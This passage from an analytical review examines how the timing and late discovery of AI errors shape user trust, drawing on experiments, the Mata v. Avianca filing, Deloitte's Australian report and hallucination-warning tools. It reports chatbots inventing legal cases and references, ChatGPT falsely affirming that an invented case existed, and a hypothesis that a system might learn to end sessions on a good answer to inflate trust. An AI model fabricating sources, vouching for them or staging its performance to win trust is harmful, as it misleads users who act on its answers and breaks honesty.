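Two other experiments suggest the opposite. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) asked 364 people to work with an AI system that labelled images. Some played a military operator looking for security threats, and others played a moderator protecting teenagers on social media. For each of 14 images, participants said whether they agreed with the AI's label and then saw the correct label.

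The system made either no errors or one false alarm, which came on the first image, on the last image or at a random point. The false alarm was either severe or minor, as a separate group of 117 people had judged beforehand. Participants filled in a trust questionnaire once, after the last image. It was scored from 1 to 5, and the averages combine the two roles.

| | Error on first image | Error on last image | Error at random point | No error |
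|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.05 | 3.40 |
| Minor | 3.24 | 3.30 | 3.27 | 3.26 |

Trust was lowest after a severe error on the last image. Minor errors made no visible difference to trust at any position. The feedback may have contributed to this, because in the paper's sample screen it corrects the label and describes the mistake as "a very minor misclassification".

The evidence that a late error lowers trust more than an early one is weaker than the paper's conclusions suggest. Freel and colleagues report significant differences between conditions only in the military role. There, a severe error on the last image lowered trust compared with no error or a minor one, but they do not list a significant difference between a severe error on the last image and one on the first. With the two roles combined, the difference in trust between those two conditions is 0.26 points.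 If the groups were of equal size, this is about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance even without correcting for multiple comparisons.

The last column shows ratings from people who saw no error. Their average ratings should be similar whether they were assigned to the "severe" or the "minor" condition, but they differ by 0.14 points, so a gap of 0.26 is only suggestive. When Freel and colleagues excluded these people, timing still had a significant effect overall (p = 0.047), but the tendency for the effect of severe errors to depend more on timing was not significant (p = 0.08).

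Participants' comments show trust recovering after a bad start. One person in the social media role wrote that the system "went from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool". People in the military role were less forgiving, and some remained cautious after a severe first error, however well the system performed afterwards.

Freel and colleagues worry that a company could exploit this pattern by arranging for a session to end on a good answer. A system trained to maximise users' satisfaction might also learn to do this by itself. They present both possibilities as hypotheses and did not test them.

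In *When the AI is wrong*, Mesters used a simulated chemical plant. The 197 participants included in the analysis estimated how much of an image was orange, which represented a reactive substance in a container. They then saw an AI assistant's recommendation and gave a final estimate. The assistant was wrong in 10 percent of trials, either early or late in the session.

Mesters measured dependence with an index called weight on advice, usually defined as

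weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A person who first says 40 percent, sees a recommendation of 60 and settles on 50 has a weight on advice of 0.5. People considered the assistant more trustworthy when it had erred early, although Mesters had expected early errors to harm trust and dependence more than late ones. Weight on advice did not differ significantly between the groups, which fits the finding in *When Algorithms Err* that timing matters little when people can choose how much of a prediction to use.

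### Does the answer depend on when researchers ask?

Putting the four experiments side by side makes the conflict look less serious.

| | Effect on trust ratings | Effect on dependence |
|---|---|---|
| *When Algorithms Err* | – | Early error worse and longer-lasting |
| Kahr and colleagues | Drop and quick recovery after both | Significant drop only after early error |
| Mesters | Late error worse | No significant difference |
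| Freel and colleagues | Late error worse if severe | – |

Early errors do more harm in the right-hand column, and late errors do more harm in the middle column. These results conflict partly because researchers measured both trust and behaviour, which often differ.

But the time of measurement could produce much of the same pattern. Imagine a user who reads 20 answers, one of them wrong, and always notices the error. The user might judge the assistant by the share of answers that have been right so far. Or the user might give recent answers more weight, for instance by the rule

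new opinion = 0.8 × old opinion + 0.2 × latest answer

where a right answer counts as 100 percent, a wrong one as 0 and the user starts at 100. The table shows the opinion that each rule produces.

| | Just after the error | Average over the session | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain count, 3rd answer wrong | 67% | 90% | 95% |
| Plain count, 18th answer wrong | 94% | 99% | 95% |
| Recent answers weigh more, 3rd wrong | 80% | 95% | Almost 100% |
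| Recent answers weigh more, 18th wrong | 80% | 98% | 87% |

Under both rules, an early error lowers the session average more than a late one, because more of the session is left for it to affect. It does not leave a lower opinion at the end under either rule. A researcher who averages behaviour over all the trials would therefore tend to find early errors worse, while one who gives a questionnaire at the end would find late errors worse, or no difference, even if participants responded to errors in exactly the same way.

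People probably do something in between. The smaller drop after a late error in *When Algorithms Err* fits the plain count, which changes less as answers accumulate. The low ratings after a severe last-image error fit the other rule better, because under a plain count both groups would have ended with the same score, 13 right out of 14. Neither rule accounts for severity, which mattered at least as much as timing in that experiment.

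The conditions also differ in how many correct answers follow the error. An error on the first of 14 images is followed by 13 correct labels, while an error on the last is followed by none. People who answer a questionnaire right after a serious mistake have had no chance to regain trust. Since rated trust recovered quickly from late errors in the legal task, a few more correctly labeled images might have closed much of the gap. To separate the two influences, researchers could follow every error with the same number of correct answers and vary only how many come before it. For example, they could compare an error on the second image with one on the eighth, each followed by six correct labels.

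In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) asked 68 clinicians, mostly nurses, to judge 21 fictional patient cases with AI advice. The clinicians learned after each case whether the advice had been correct. The first four recommendations were right and the next two were wrong. By the end, 11 of the 21 had been wrong, which brought the system's accuracy down from 100 percent after four cases to 48 percent, but trust fell by only about half a point on a seven-point scale. Trust declined in one of the two sets of cases but not in the other, which had a time limit as well as different cases.

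The clinicians rated each recommendation rather than the system as a whole, which may partly explain the small decline. They could give a sensible-looking recommendation a good rating even after seeing several bad ones. They rated wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones, so a researcher who looked only at the ratings would have underestimated the risk.

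### Errors that only some people notice

The timing of errors can affect trust only if people notice them. Mesters suspects that many participants did not, which could explain why timing made no difference to their use of the advice. But this cannot fully explain the results, because the trust ratings would not have differed if nobody had noticed the errors.

Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, tested the importance of noticing mistakes more directly by comparing people who had studied entomology at university for at least a year with people who knew little or nothing about it. They showed 116 participants 40 photographs of insects, spiders and similar animals, each with a name supposedly supplied by an image classifier. Of the 40 names, 19 were right. Some participants saw all the correct names first, and the others saw all the wrong ones first.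 Everyone rated their trust from 1 to 7 after every five photographs.

The timing of the errors made a large difference to trust among people who knew insects well. Those who saw the errors first had lower average trust than any other group. Timing had no comparable effect on the novices, whose trust stayed high although more than half of the names were wrong. Like the students who received no feedback in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the novices could not tell a good record from a bad one.

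Early errors pull down a session average even if people just keep count, so the low average among the experienced participants is not enough to prove that first impressions last. The changes in trust are more informative. By a plain count, the classifier's record would rise from 0 to 48 percent for people who saw the errors first and fall from 100 to 48 percent for the others, so trust should move about equally far in both groups. But it changed much less among the experienced people who saw the errors first, and nineteen correct names in a row did not restore their trust. This could be a lasting first impression, or people may lose trust more readily than they gain it, as Yaniv and Kleinberger found with human advisers.

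With a chatbot, the effect of an error's timing on trust may depend on which topics the user asks about first. A tax adviser who first tests a new assistant on tax law will probably catch its early mistakes and may dismiss it too soon. If the same adviser starts with questions about gardening, they could easily miss the early mistakes and already trust the assistant by the time it gets a tax question wrong.

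### An early error that comes to light late

All of these timing experiments varied when the error occurred. Participants could notice it while it was on the screen, or seconds later when the correct label appeared. None of the experiments concealed an early error and revealed it at the end of the session. If a person learns in June that a reference from January was invented, the error occurred early but was discovered late, and the experiments do not show whether the time of the error or the time of its discovery would matter more.

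Even simple rules for updating an opinion give different results here. Suppose that the third of 20 answers is wrong and the user finds out just after the eighteenth. A user who simply counts correct answers would lower the assistant's score from 100 to 94 percent. For a user who gives recent answers more weight, the drop depends on whether the error is dated to the answer or to its discovery. It would be less than one point in the first case and 20 points in the second. These calculations leave out any doubt the error may cast on the other 17 answers.

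## Errors discovered long afterwards: court filings, a consultancy report and a user survey

In the timing experiments, the system made an error, somebody recognised it and a researcher measured trust, all within one session. At work, weeks or months can pass before anyone recognises an error, and by then people may have filed the text containing it in court or published it. The Royal Majesty's GPS fault went unnoticed for about 33 hours. The invented sources in an American court filing and in a report for the Australian government went unnoticed for longer, and official documents record most of what happened.

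### Invented cases in a New York court

In February 2022, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a serving cart. Avianca responded that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. According to Judge Castel's opinion in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), one of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had only limited access to federal cases through his research service, so he turned to ChatGPT. He had never used it before and thought it was a "super search engine". He asked it for cases that supported extending the deadline, and it made them up.

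The invented cases reached the court on 1 March 2023. Schwartz could not practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the document. LoDuca checked the style and grammar but read none of the cases, because he trusted Schwartz, with whom he had worked for more than 25 years.

Avianca's lawyers recognised the problem within two weeks. On 15 March they told the court that they could not find most of the cases, and they listed seven. The court could not find them either, and in April it ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies. The lawyers sent excerpts that ChatGPT had written. They did not admit where the cases came from until 25 May, after Castel had threatened LoDuca with sanctions. On 22 June, Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

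It is harder to say when Schwartz himself recognised the error. He had looked up one of the cases, *Varghese*, and failed to find it, but told the court he had assumed it was unpublished or difficult to access. He had also found two of ChatGPT's other citations in his firm's database, which may have reassured him. He said he could not imagine that ChatGPT had invented several cases until he saw the court's order of 4 May. Castel did not believe him, and concluded that Schwartz had consciously avoided confirming what he had strong reason to suspect.

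A student in a laboratory study loses nothing by deciding that an assistant was wrong, but a lawyer who has already filed the assistant's answer has to admit a professional failure, which gives him a motive to keep looking for innocent explanations. If that motive is common, delay makes errors harder to recognise as well as more damaging, and a user's own account of when they lost trust becomes less reliable.

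Anyone who read the excerpts could have found plenty of signs that the opinions were invented. *Varghese* begins as a claim over one man's death and turns into another man's complaint about an overbooked flight. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". Another of the opinions cites itself as a precedent.

Even after the fabrications became known, the lawyers defending Schwartz and his firm accidentally listed three of the invented cases as authorities in their own brief. They then noticed the mistake and corrected it.

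### Invented references in a government report

In December 2024, the Australian government hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and software it uses to penalise welfare recipients who miss obligations such as job appointments. The contract was worth about A$440,000, and the final report was dated 4 July 2025.

There had been a possible warning three days earlier. Emails released by the client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, include an official's list of "formatting issues" in the draft, among them broken links in 11 footnotes. Most had only a stray space in the address, but three led to missing pages. A missing page usually means that somebody moved it, but it can also mean that the source never existed.

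On 22 August, a journalist asked the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations about sources that a welfare academic, whom Fortune (2025) names as Rudge, could not find. The enquiry, which the department also released, lists two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that she had written neither. Deloitte had cited one of them on five pages. The list also includes a journal article that apparently did not exist and a real article under an invented title. Five days later, the journalist asked about a quotation from a judge. Deloitte had attributed it to paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs.

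Deloitte explained the errors in a letter of 2 September, which the Department of Finance later released. At the end of the project, staff had given AI tools a list of sources and some draft citations, and asked them for complete citations in the right style. They had also used AI to shorten a summary of a court case. Deloitte's reviewers caught some of the resulting errors before delivery but missed others.

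Finding one invented reference did not show which others were wrong, so the employment department's staff checked the references one by one. Their list has 45 entries for the first 44 footnotes of the final report. They marked 32 entries as accurate and 13 as needing review. They could not find four of the sources. Most of the other flagged entries had smaller errors, such as a wrong date, a misnamed author or the wrong parliamentary committee. AI may not have caused all of these errors, but staff had to spend time finding each one.

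On 8 September, the department demanded repayment of the last instalment, A$97,587.11. It also disputed Deloitte's claim to have explained the cause of the errors. The department had agreed to the use of AI tools for analysing computer code, but said that nobody had told it that generative AI had caused the faulty citations. Deloitte sent a corrected report on 26 September, which appeared online on 3 October, according to Region, an Australian news site. Deloitte's chief executive apologised in a letter of 14 October, and Deloitte (2025) admitted that staff had not followed review procedures. The corrected version also contained errors. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) carries a note that a further corrected version replaced it on 3 February 2026.

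Deloitte maintains that the errors did not affect its findings or recommendations. That is plausible if AI was used only to tidy the citations after the analysis was complete. But a claim whose cited source does not exist lacks published support, whatever its writers knew. Readers also cannot tell from a corrected footnote whether the new source informed the argument or was found afterwards.

### Who lost trust in whom

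| | *Mata v. Avianca* | Deloitte's report |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the document | 1 March 2023 | 4 July 2025 |
| First recorded challenge | 15 March (day 14) | 22 August (day 49) |
| First recorded admission of AI's role | 25 May (day 85) | 2 September (day 60) |
| Financial consequence | $5,000 penalty, 22 June (day 113) | Repayment demand, 8 September (day 66) |
| Measurement of trust in the AI system | None | None |

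In both cases, outsiders recognised the fabrications. Avianca's lawyers had a stronger motive than the users because they wanted to defeat the argument, and the academic knew the literature better. Invented sources in a document without such readers could presumably go unnoticed much longer.

The visible damage fell on the people who had passed the fabrications on. Castel wrote at length about the lawyers' bad faith, and said the record would look quite different if they had admitted what they had done soon after Avianca's challenge. The Australian Greens, a political party that had questioned officials about the Deloitte contract, said in *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025) that the firm refunded less than a quarter of its fee. Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) reported that by December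 the Department of Finance was reviewing Deloitte's place on a list of approved suppliers.

An experiment with 157 people suggests that clients may generally judge the person they deal with directly. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had participants plan university courses with a human adviser, who in some conditions overlooked an invalid choice. Participants had less trust in an adviser who had made this mistake, even though the adviser or an AI assistant always corrected it before the schedule was final. Seeing the AI correct the mistake did not raise their trust in the AI. But the mistakes were the adviser's own, so the experiment does not show how clients divide the blame when a person passes on an AI system's fabrication.

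### Counting the court cases

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions involving AI-hallucinated content. It mainly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on such content. Charlotin leaves out mere accusations, with a few exceptions, and does not try to count every fake citation.

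Charlotin's count of cases involving hallucinations in legal filings had reached 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), up from 1,455 in mid-May. Yet new cases seem to be getting rarer, with 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools. He also thinks the total is fairly small, all things considered.

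The decline may be real, but delays make its size uncertain. In *Mata*, 113 days passed between the filing and the decision, so a count of decisions partly reflects what lawyers filed months earlier. Charlotin also needs time to find the decisions. If the quarterly figures go by decision date, and the second quarter's cases were spread evenly, about 1,630 of the cases now in the database had been decided by mid-May, about 175 more than he had listed at the time. The counts for the latest quarters may therefore still rise.

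The database has the same limitation as the seen error rate, because it can include only fabrications that somebody noticed. Opposing lawyers and judges now know to look for invented cases, so they probably catch a larger share of them than in 2023, which makes a fall in such cases more believable. But a real case that does not support the argument is much harder to spot than an invented one. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, warns of AI-written arguments that quietly harm the client. If such errors replaced invented cases, the count could fall without an equal improvement in accuracy.

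### Why continued use does not measure trust

Lawyers have kept using AI despite this publicity. Hicks cites a survey in which 96 percent of summer associates (law students with temporary jobs at law firms) said they used AI at work in 2026, up from 80 percent a year earlier.

People can use an AI assistant more without trusting it more. Suppose a lawyer needs five hours to write a brief alone. With an assistant, she needs one hour for the draft and two to check every citation and quotation. She saves two hours even if she believes nothing until she has checked it. Her use would fall only if checking took long enough to cancel the saving, or if she could not check well enough.

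People may also use a tool because their employer expects it or because they have no alternative. Hicks notes that most of the decisions in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves, often because they cannot get a lawyer. The people who use AI most may not be those who have noticed its errors. To learn whether discovering an error changed anyone's trust, researchers have to ask people who discovered one.

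### A survey of 192 people

For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany, Switzerland and Austria, about their experience with ChatGPT and similar systems. The survey ran from 6 December 2024 to 8 January 2025. Of the 187 respondents who had used such a system, 49 percent said that hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20 percent reported a small loss of trust and 31 percent a large one.

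Ryser and colleagues conclude that people respond to hallucinations by adjusting their trust to the situation, not by becoming generally mistrustful. Many survey answers support this. One participant would trust ChatGPT completely if a mistake did not matter, but only "70-80%" if the answer had to be right. Still, about half of the users reported losing some trust, and nearly a third reported losing a lot.

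"Unchanged" is also ambiguous. It includes people who were sceptical from the start and had little trust to lose. It may also include many who had never noticed a hallucination, since only 68 percent were sure they had experienced one. The published figures do not combine the two questions, but they do limit what share of those who had noticed a hallucination lost trust. If everyone without a definite experience reported unchanged trust, that share was 75 percent (51 out of 68). If everyone without one reported a loss, it was only 28 percent (19 out of 68). The higher figure seems nearer the truth, because people have less reason to lose trust over errors they have not noticed, although some participants did.

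The questionnaire included an example of a hallucination, and at least two participants apparently lost trust when they saw it. One wrote that "every answer AI has ever given me" now made them feel insecure. The other had used ChatGPT to summarise a lot of texts and wondered whether to stop using it altogether.

Neither had identified a false answer in their own use, but learning that such errors happen was enough to make them doubt answers they had accepted long before. An invented reference in January casts doubt mainly on similar references, whereas learning that a chatbot can invent things casts doubt on everything it has written, including correct answers. Ryser and colleagues also measured this loss of trust within minutes of its cause. Ratings taken that soon after a severe error were low in the image-labelling experiment too, and the survey cannot show whether these two people still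 felt the same a month later.

Other participants described losing trust gradually over months of use. Since participants answered only once and from memory, the survey doesn't reliably show when an error occurred or when it was discovered. Participants were recruited through a university's channels, email and LinkedIn, so the percentages may not hold for users in general.

Participants' use of ChatGPT also did not always match their trust in it. One said that hallucinations had made them somewhat suspicious but that they used it as much as before. Some who said they always checked its answers admitted elsewhere that they accepted its summaries without question.

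### Ten fabrications, found early or late

An invented example shows what late discovery can change even if the number of errors stays the same. Two people each ask an assistant 100 questions over ten weeks, and each receives ten answers that contain fabrications. One person recognises all ten immediately. The other recognises three immediately and learns of the remaining seven in week ten, when a colleague checks everything. Both act on every answer they have not rejected and judge the assistant by the share of answers they know to be wrong.

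| | All ten found at once | Three found at once, seven in week ten |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated error rate before the colleague's check | 10% | 3% |
| Estimated error rate afterwards | 10% | 10% |
| Fabrications acted on | 0 | 7 |
| Share caught by the user's own checking | 10 in 10 | 3 in 10 |

Both end with the same estimate of the assistant's accuracy. But the second person has acted on seven fabrications, and now also knows that their own checking caught only three in ten. That changes what the next 100 answers mean. If they again notice three errors, they should no longer assume that there are only three:

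estimated error rate = seen error rate / detection rate = 3% / 0.3 = 10%

Passing their check also means less than they thought. Of the 97 answers that they originally accepted, seven were false, or about 7 percent.

Ten fabrications are too few to measure a detection rate well. The 95 percent confidence interval for three catches in ten runs from about 7 to 65 percent, so if this person notices three errors in the next 100 answers, the actual total could be fewer than 5 or more than 40. This person could reasonably become more cautious than the first, although both know that the assistant was wrong ten times.

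A trust questionnaire might not detect that caution. The second person may blame the assistant for sounding so convincing, or themselves for not checking. Someone who loses confidence in their own judgement could depend on the assistant more, as people sometimes do when they find a task hard.

People who give recent events more weight would react differently. Under the rule from the timing calculations, each new result makes up 20 percent of a person's opinion. If the person counts an error on the day they discover it, seven discoveries in a row would cut a near-perfect opinion to 0.8⁷, or 21 percent, whereas finding one error every ten answers would never have cut it much below 80 percent. Ten correct answers after the seven discoveries would bring the opinion back to about 92 percent, so a survey on the day of the discoveries would show a much lower opinion than one taken soon afterwards.

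### Does late discovery do more harm?

People often assume, with good reason, that an error hurts trust more if it comes to light late. The user has had time to build on the answer, several errors may surface together, and each one makes the user wonder what else went unnoticed. But a user who learns of an old error may have had months of good results since, and familiarity seems to make people more tolerant. The user may also decide that the error came from an older model and is weak evidence about the current one.

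The court case and the Deloitte report cannot show how delayed discovery affects trust, since nobody measured trust in either, and the survey did not record how long each error had stayed hidden. A direct test would give everyone the same answers, including the same fabrications, then reveal the errors to a random half at once and to the rest after a delay. The researchers would have to measure trust equally long after each disclosure to avoid the problem of the timing experiments. They would also need to let some participants act on the answers before disclosure and prevent others from doing so, to separate the effect of the delay from the effect of any damage caused by acting on the errors.

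Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, revealed an error after only a short delay and had no group that learned of it immediately. They tested whether it matters who reveals the error.

### Who reports the error

Sen and Lee's 120 participants chatted with Drew, a friendly chatbot, about everyday things such as favourite dishes. Drew then made a false claim about health, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, participants learned from Drew, from an "expert" chatbot called Dr. Kerry or from a web page that the claim was wrong. The whole conversation took about 15 minutes.

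| Average rating of Drew (1–7) | Drew corrected itself | Expert chatbot corrected Drew | Web page corrected Drew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 5.59 | 4.79 | 4.76 |
| Expertise | 5.52 | 4.72 | 4.78 |

All three corrections reduced belief in the false claim about equally, but participants thought better of Drew if it had corrected itself. Several took the correction as a sign of honesty. The differences of 0.7 to 0.8 points were statistically significant, though the groups were small.

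Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction did not damage Drew's credibility. Their design cannot establish this, because participants rated Drew's credibility only after the correction and no group talked to a version of Drew that had made no error. Self-correction may have done less damage than the alternatives. Whether Drew deserved the higher ratings is also debatable, because it had made the same mistake in every group. A chatbot that finds its own errors is more useful than one that does not, but Drew's correction was scripted and gave no evidence that it would catch its next error.

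An apology may matter less than the correction. In *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025), 162 people read conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake, apologised and corrected it. They chose between a bare apology, one that explained the mistake and one that expressed sympathy. They generally preferred explanations, but showed no clear preference when the chatbot had invented a reference. The participants were judging a fictional user's conversation, and the experiment measured which apology they preferred, not how much they trusted the chatbot afterwards. The chatbot also corrected its mistake in every version, so the results do not show how much an apology helps if the next reference is invented too.

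The fictional user had found the invented reference herself and told the chatbot. Schwartz came close to doing the same when he asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. ChatGPT replied that the case "does indeed exist" and that he could find it in two legal databases.

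## Automatic hallucination warnings: where the alarm research applies directly

A separate checking tool might have helped Schwartz more. Such a tool estimates how likely each part of an assistant's answer is to be wrong and marks the doubtful parts, often with a coloured background.

A tool that automatically warns of hallucinations is an alarm in the original sense, because each claim is either true or false and the tool either marks it or doesn't.

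| | Marked | Unmarked |
|---|---|---|
| False claim | Hit | Miss |
| True claim | False alarm | Correct rejection |

Unlike an essay, a tool that checks the essay has a false-alarm rate, because anyone can count the true claims and see how many the tool marked. This means d′ and both predictive values can be calculated again. The absence of a mark is also informative, like a smoke detector's silence. Users comply with the tool when they doubt the claims it marks, and rely on it when they accept the claims it leaves unmarked.

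Omissions still fit badly, because there is no text to highlight. A tool can warn about an omission only by flagging the whole answer, which leaves the reader to work out what is missing.

The size of the unit also matters. Suppose a tool wrongly marks 5 percent of true claims, independently of one another. The probability that an answer with 20 true claims gets at least one false mark is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

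A tool that seems accurate on individual claims would raise a false alarm in nearly two thirds of such answers. Published scores are therefore hard to compare. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, point out that tests of hallucination detectors differ in what they count as a hallucination and in the unit they score. A result can change substantially depending even on where annotators mark the start and end of a false passage.

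### How well models catch errors

Park and colleagues asked both language models and 800 human participants whether an explanation contained an error. They also varied the models' prompt to test how much its wording matters. One prompt asked only about factual or logical errors, like the question given to participants. Another defined omissions, contradictions and hallucinations. The last also told the model to check whether a necessary premise was missing. The d′ values are calculated from the paper's figures.

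| Prompt | Clean explanations flagged | Omissions caught | Hallucinations caught | d′ for omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General question | 20% | 31% | 82% | 0.35 |
| Definitions | 20% | 79% | 99% | 1.65 |
| Missing premise | 50% | 90% | 80% | 1.28 |

People had a d′ of about 0.75 for omissions. The model did worse than people when it was asked the general question, but much better than them when it was given definitions.

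The missing-premise prompt did more than lower the checker's threshold. At a d′ of 1.65, a checker that caught 90 percent of omissions would flag about 36 percent of clean explanations, but the checker given this prompt flagged 50 percent. It also missed a fifth of the hallucinations, though it had missed almost none with the definitions prompt. Park and colleagues suggest that the model over-applied the category it had been told to look for.

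All these rates may overstate how well the checks work, because the researchers kept an altered explanation only if a model confirmed the intended error. The checks were also inconsistent from run to run. When the researchers ran a check five times on each of 50 explanations with omissions, it caught only 42 percent of the omissions in at least one run.

### What the extra sensitivity costs

If one explanation in five has an omission and the rest are sound, the two better prompts would give these results for every 1,000 explanations.

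| | Definitions | Missing premise |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions flagged | 158 | 180 |
| Sound explanations flagged | 160 | 400 |
| Omissions not flagged | 42 | 20 |
| Sound explanations not flagged | 640 | 400 |
| PPV: a flag is right | 50% | 31% |
| NPV: an unflagged explanation is sound | 94% | 95% |

The missing-premise prompt catches 22 more omissions and raises 262 more flags. If checking a flag takes two minutes and always resolves it, catching each extra omission takes about 24 minutes, compared with 4 minutes for each omission the definitions prompt catches. That time is worth spending on a drug dose but not on a restaurant tip. The prompt has little other benefit, because the absence of a flag becomes only one percentage point more reliable.

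As with smoke detectors, how often a flag is right depends on the base rate. If only one explanation in 20 had an omission, a flag would be right 17 percent of the time with the definitions prompt and 9 percent with the other prompt. So as assistants improve, a larger share of an unchanged checker's flags will be false, and its users may conclude that the checker has got worse.

### What the alarm findings predict

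How much a tool helps depends on both compliance and reliance. If H is the tool's hit rate, k the share of flagged omissions that the reader follows up, and m the share of unflagged ones that the reader notices alone, then

share caught = H·k + (1 − H)·m

Park's participants noticed 39 percent of omissions without a tool. With the definitions prompt, which catches 79 percent, the formula gives these totals.

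| | Reader still looks for unflagged omissions (m = 39%) | Reader accepts everything unflagged (m = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Follows up every flag (k = 100%) | 87% | 79% |
| Follows up half the flags (k = 50%) | 48% | 40% |

The tool barely helps in the bottom right-hand cell. With the general prompt, a reader who followed up every flag and accepted everything else would catch 31 percent, fewer than with no tool. The left-hand column is probably too optimistic, because the omissions a tool misses may also be the hardest for people to see.

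The alarm experiments suggest that false flags will lower readers' compliance most when checking is laborious, though this is a prediction. The Illinois students, who could check the gauge on the same screen, still agreed with most genuine alarms, whereas busy student pilots with a false-alarm-prone aid missed more than half of the failures. A reader who must open three web pages to check a flag is more like the pilots.

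False flags should also make readers warier of unmarked text, just as false alarms in the Illinois research made people less willing to rely on the alarm when it was silent. But this depends on readers recognising that a flag is false, and a novice may simply believe it.

Misses should lower reliance, but most readers will not notice them and will probably keep trusting unmarked text more than the tool's record justifies.

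### Do marks help people catch errors?

Experiments so far give little sign that highlighting alone makes people more accurate. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) reports a test in which 400 people answered law-school logic questions and estimated the number of beans in a jar. They answered first alone and then again after advice from GPT-4o, which was wrong half the time. One group saw the advice with words in red if the model had given those words a probability below about 37 percent, and in pink if the probability was between about 37 and 61 percent.

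The highlights did not measurably improve performance. According to Warren and colleagues, they led readers to accept wrong advice less often but also to reject correct advice more often. In signal detection terms, readers had changed their threshold for accepting advice without becoming much better at telling good advice from bad.

Low word probability is a rough guide to falsehood. A model may split probability between "doctor" and "physician" when either would be correct, then assign high probability to an invented date.

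Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared ways of marking uncertainty in AI answers. They asked 192 people without medical jobs eight hard medical questions and gave them AI answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or highlights on individual words.

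| | No marks | Whole answer | Steps | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Answered correctly | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. Word highlights raised agreement with right answers from 83 to 89 percent and with wrong ones from 52 to 57 percent, so they too mainly shifted the threshold, but towards acceptance. The opposite happened in the logic and bean tasks, possibly because people in those tasks had already committed to an answer before they saw the advice.

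Marks may be more useful if they show readers where to start. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that ranks doubtful passages, explains what might be wrong with each and suggests what to do about it. The study's 18 participants used a limited checking budget more efficiently with this tool than with plain confidence cues. Readers can choose their own threshold by working down the ranked list until they run out of time. The comparison doesn't show whether either is better than no marks.

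### What false flags do

None of these experiments varied the number of false flags and then measured whether people stopped using the tool, so a cry-wolf effect for hallucination warnings is still a prediction.

The closest evidence comes from a study in which Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people one chatbot answer each. Many answers carried a high- or low-confidence indicator, which the researchers assigned regardless of whether the answer was right. "High confidence" on a wrong answer resembles a miss, and "low confidence" on a right answer resembles a false alarm. Participants rated their trust before and after learning whether the answer was right.

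Warren and colleagues report that trust fell more sharply after misses than after false alarms, and suggest that designers should prefer cautious indicators. But this comparison doesn't isolate the indicator's effect, because every false alarm came with a correct answer from the chatbot and every miss with a wrong one. Among people who saw an indicator, trust on a five-point scale rose by an average of 0.45 points when the answer proved right and fell by 1.42 when it proved wrong. The indicator's confidence level made much less difference, with trust falling by an average of 0.57 points when it was high and 0.41 when it was low. People also saw only one answer, so they could not tire of repeated false warnings.

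Interviewees were forgiving of false alarms. They thought low confidence in a correct answer would be confusing but acceptable, while one said that after a confident wrong answer he would "probably not use AI again". But there were only eight interviewees, and they were imagining a single mistake, so someone who has followed up 30 useless flags may be less forgiving.

Marks can also change trust in the answer itself. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports an experiment with 4,927 Americans in which coloured highlights lowered trust in AI search results and willingness to share them. The drop was larger when only low-certainty passages were highlighted than when high-certainty passages were highlighted too. People also clicked less and spent less time on the results. So the warnings made readers more doubtful without making them look more closely, which is a poor outcome if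 the marked sentence is true.

*Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) reports that people trusted a design more, and found the answer easier to check, when it coloured every phrase by its estimated accuracy. This result may conflict less with Li and Aral's than it seems to. Li and Aral asked people whether the response was accurate and believable. In an earlier test of such designs, *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), people rated the model that had produced the response, and they may have rated it more highly because it admitted doubt. The scores in that test raised trust among people who had thought the answer inaccurate and lowered it among those who had thought it accurate.

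### Do people trust unmarked text more?

To test whether marking some text makes readers trust the unmarked text more, researchers would need to show people the same false sentence unmarked in an answer with other marks, and again in an answer from a system with no marking tool. None of these experiments did this. The prediction that readers will trust unmarked text more comes from the alarm research and has some indirect support.

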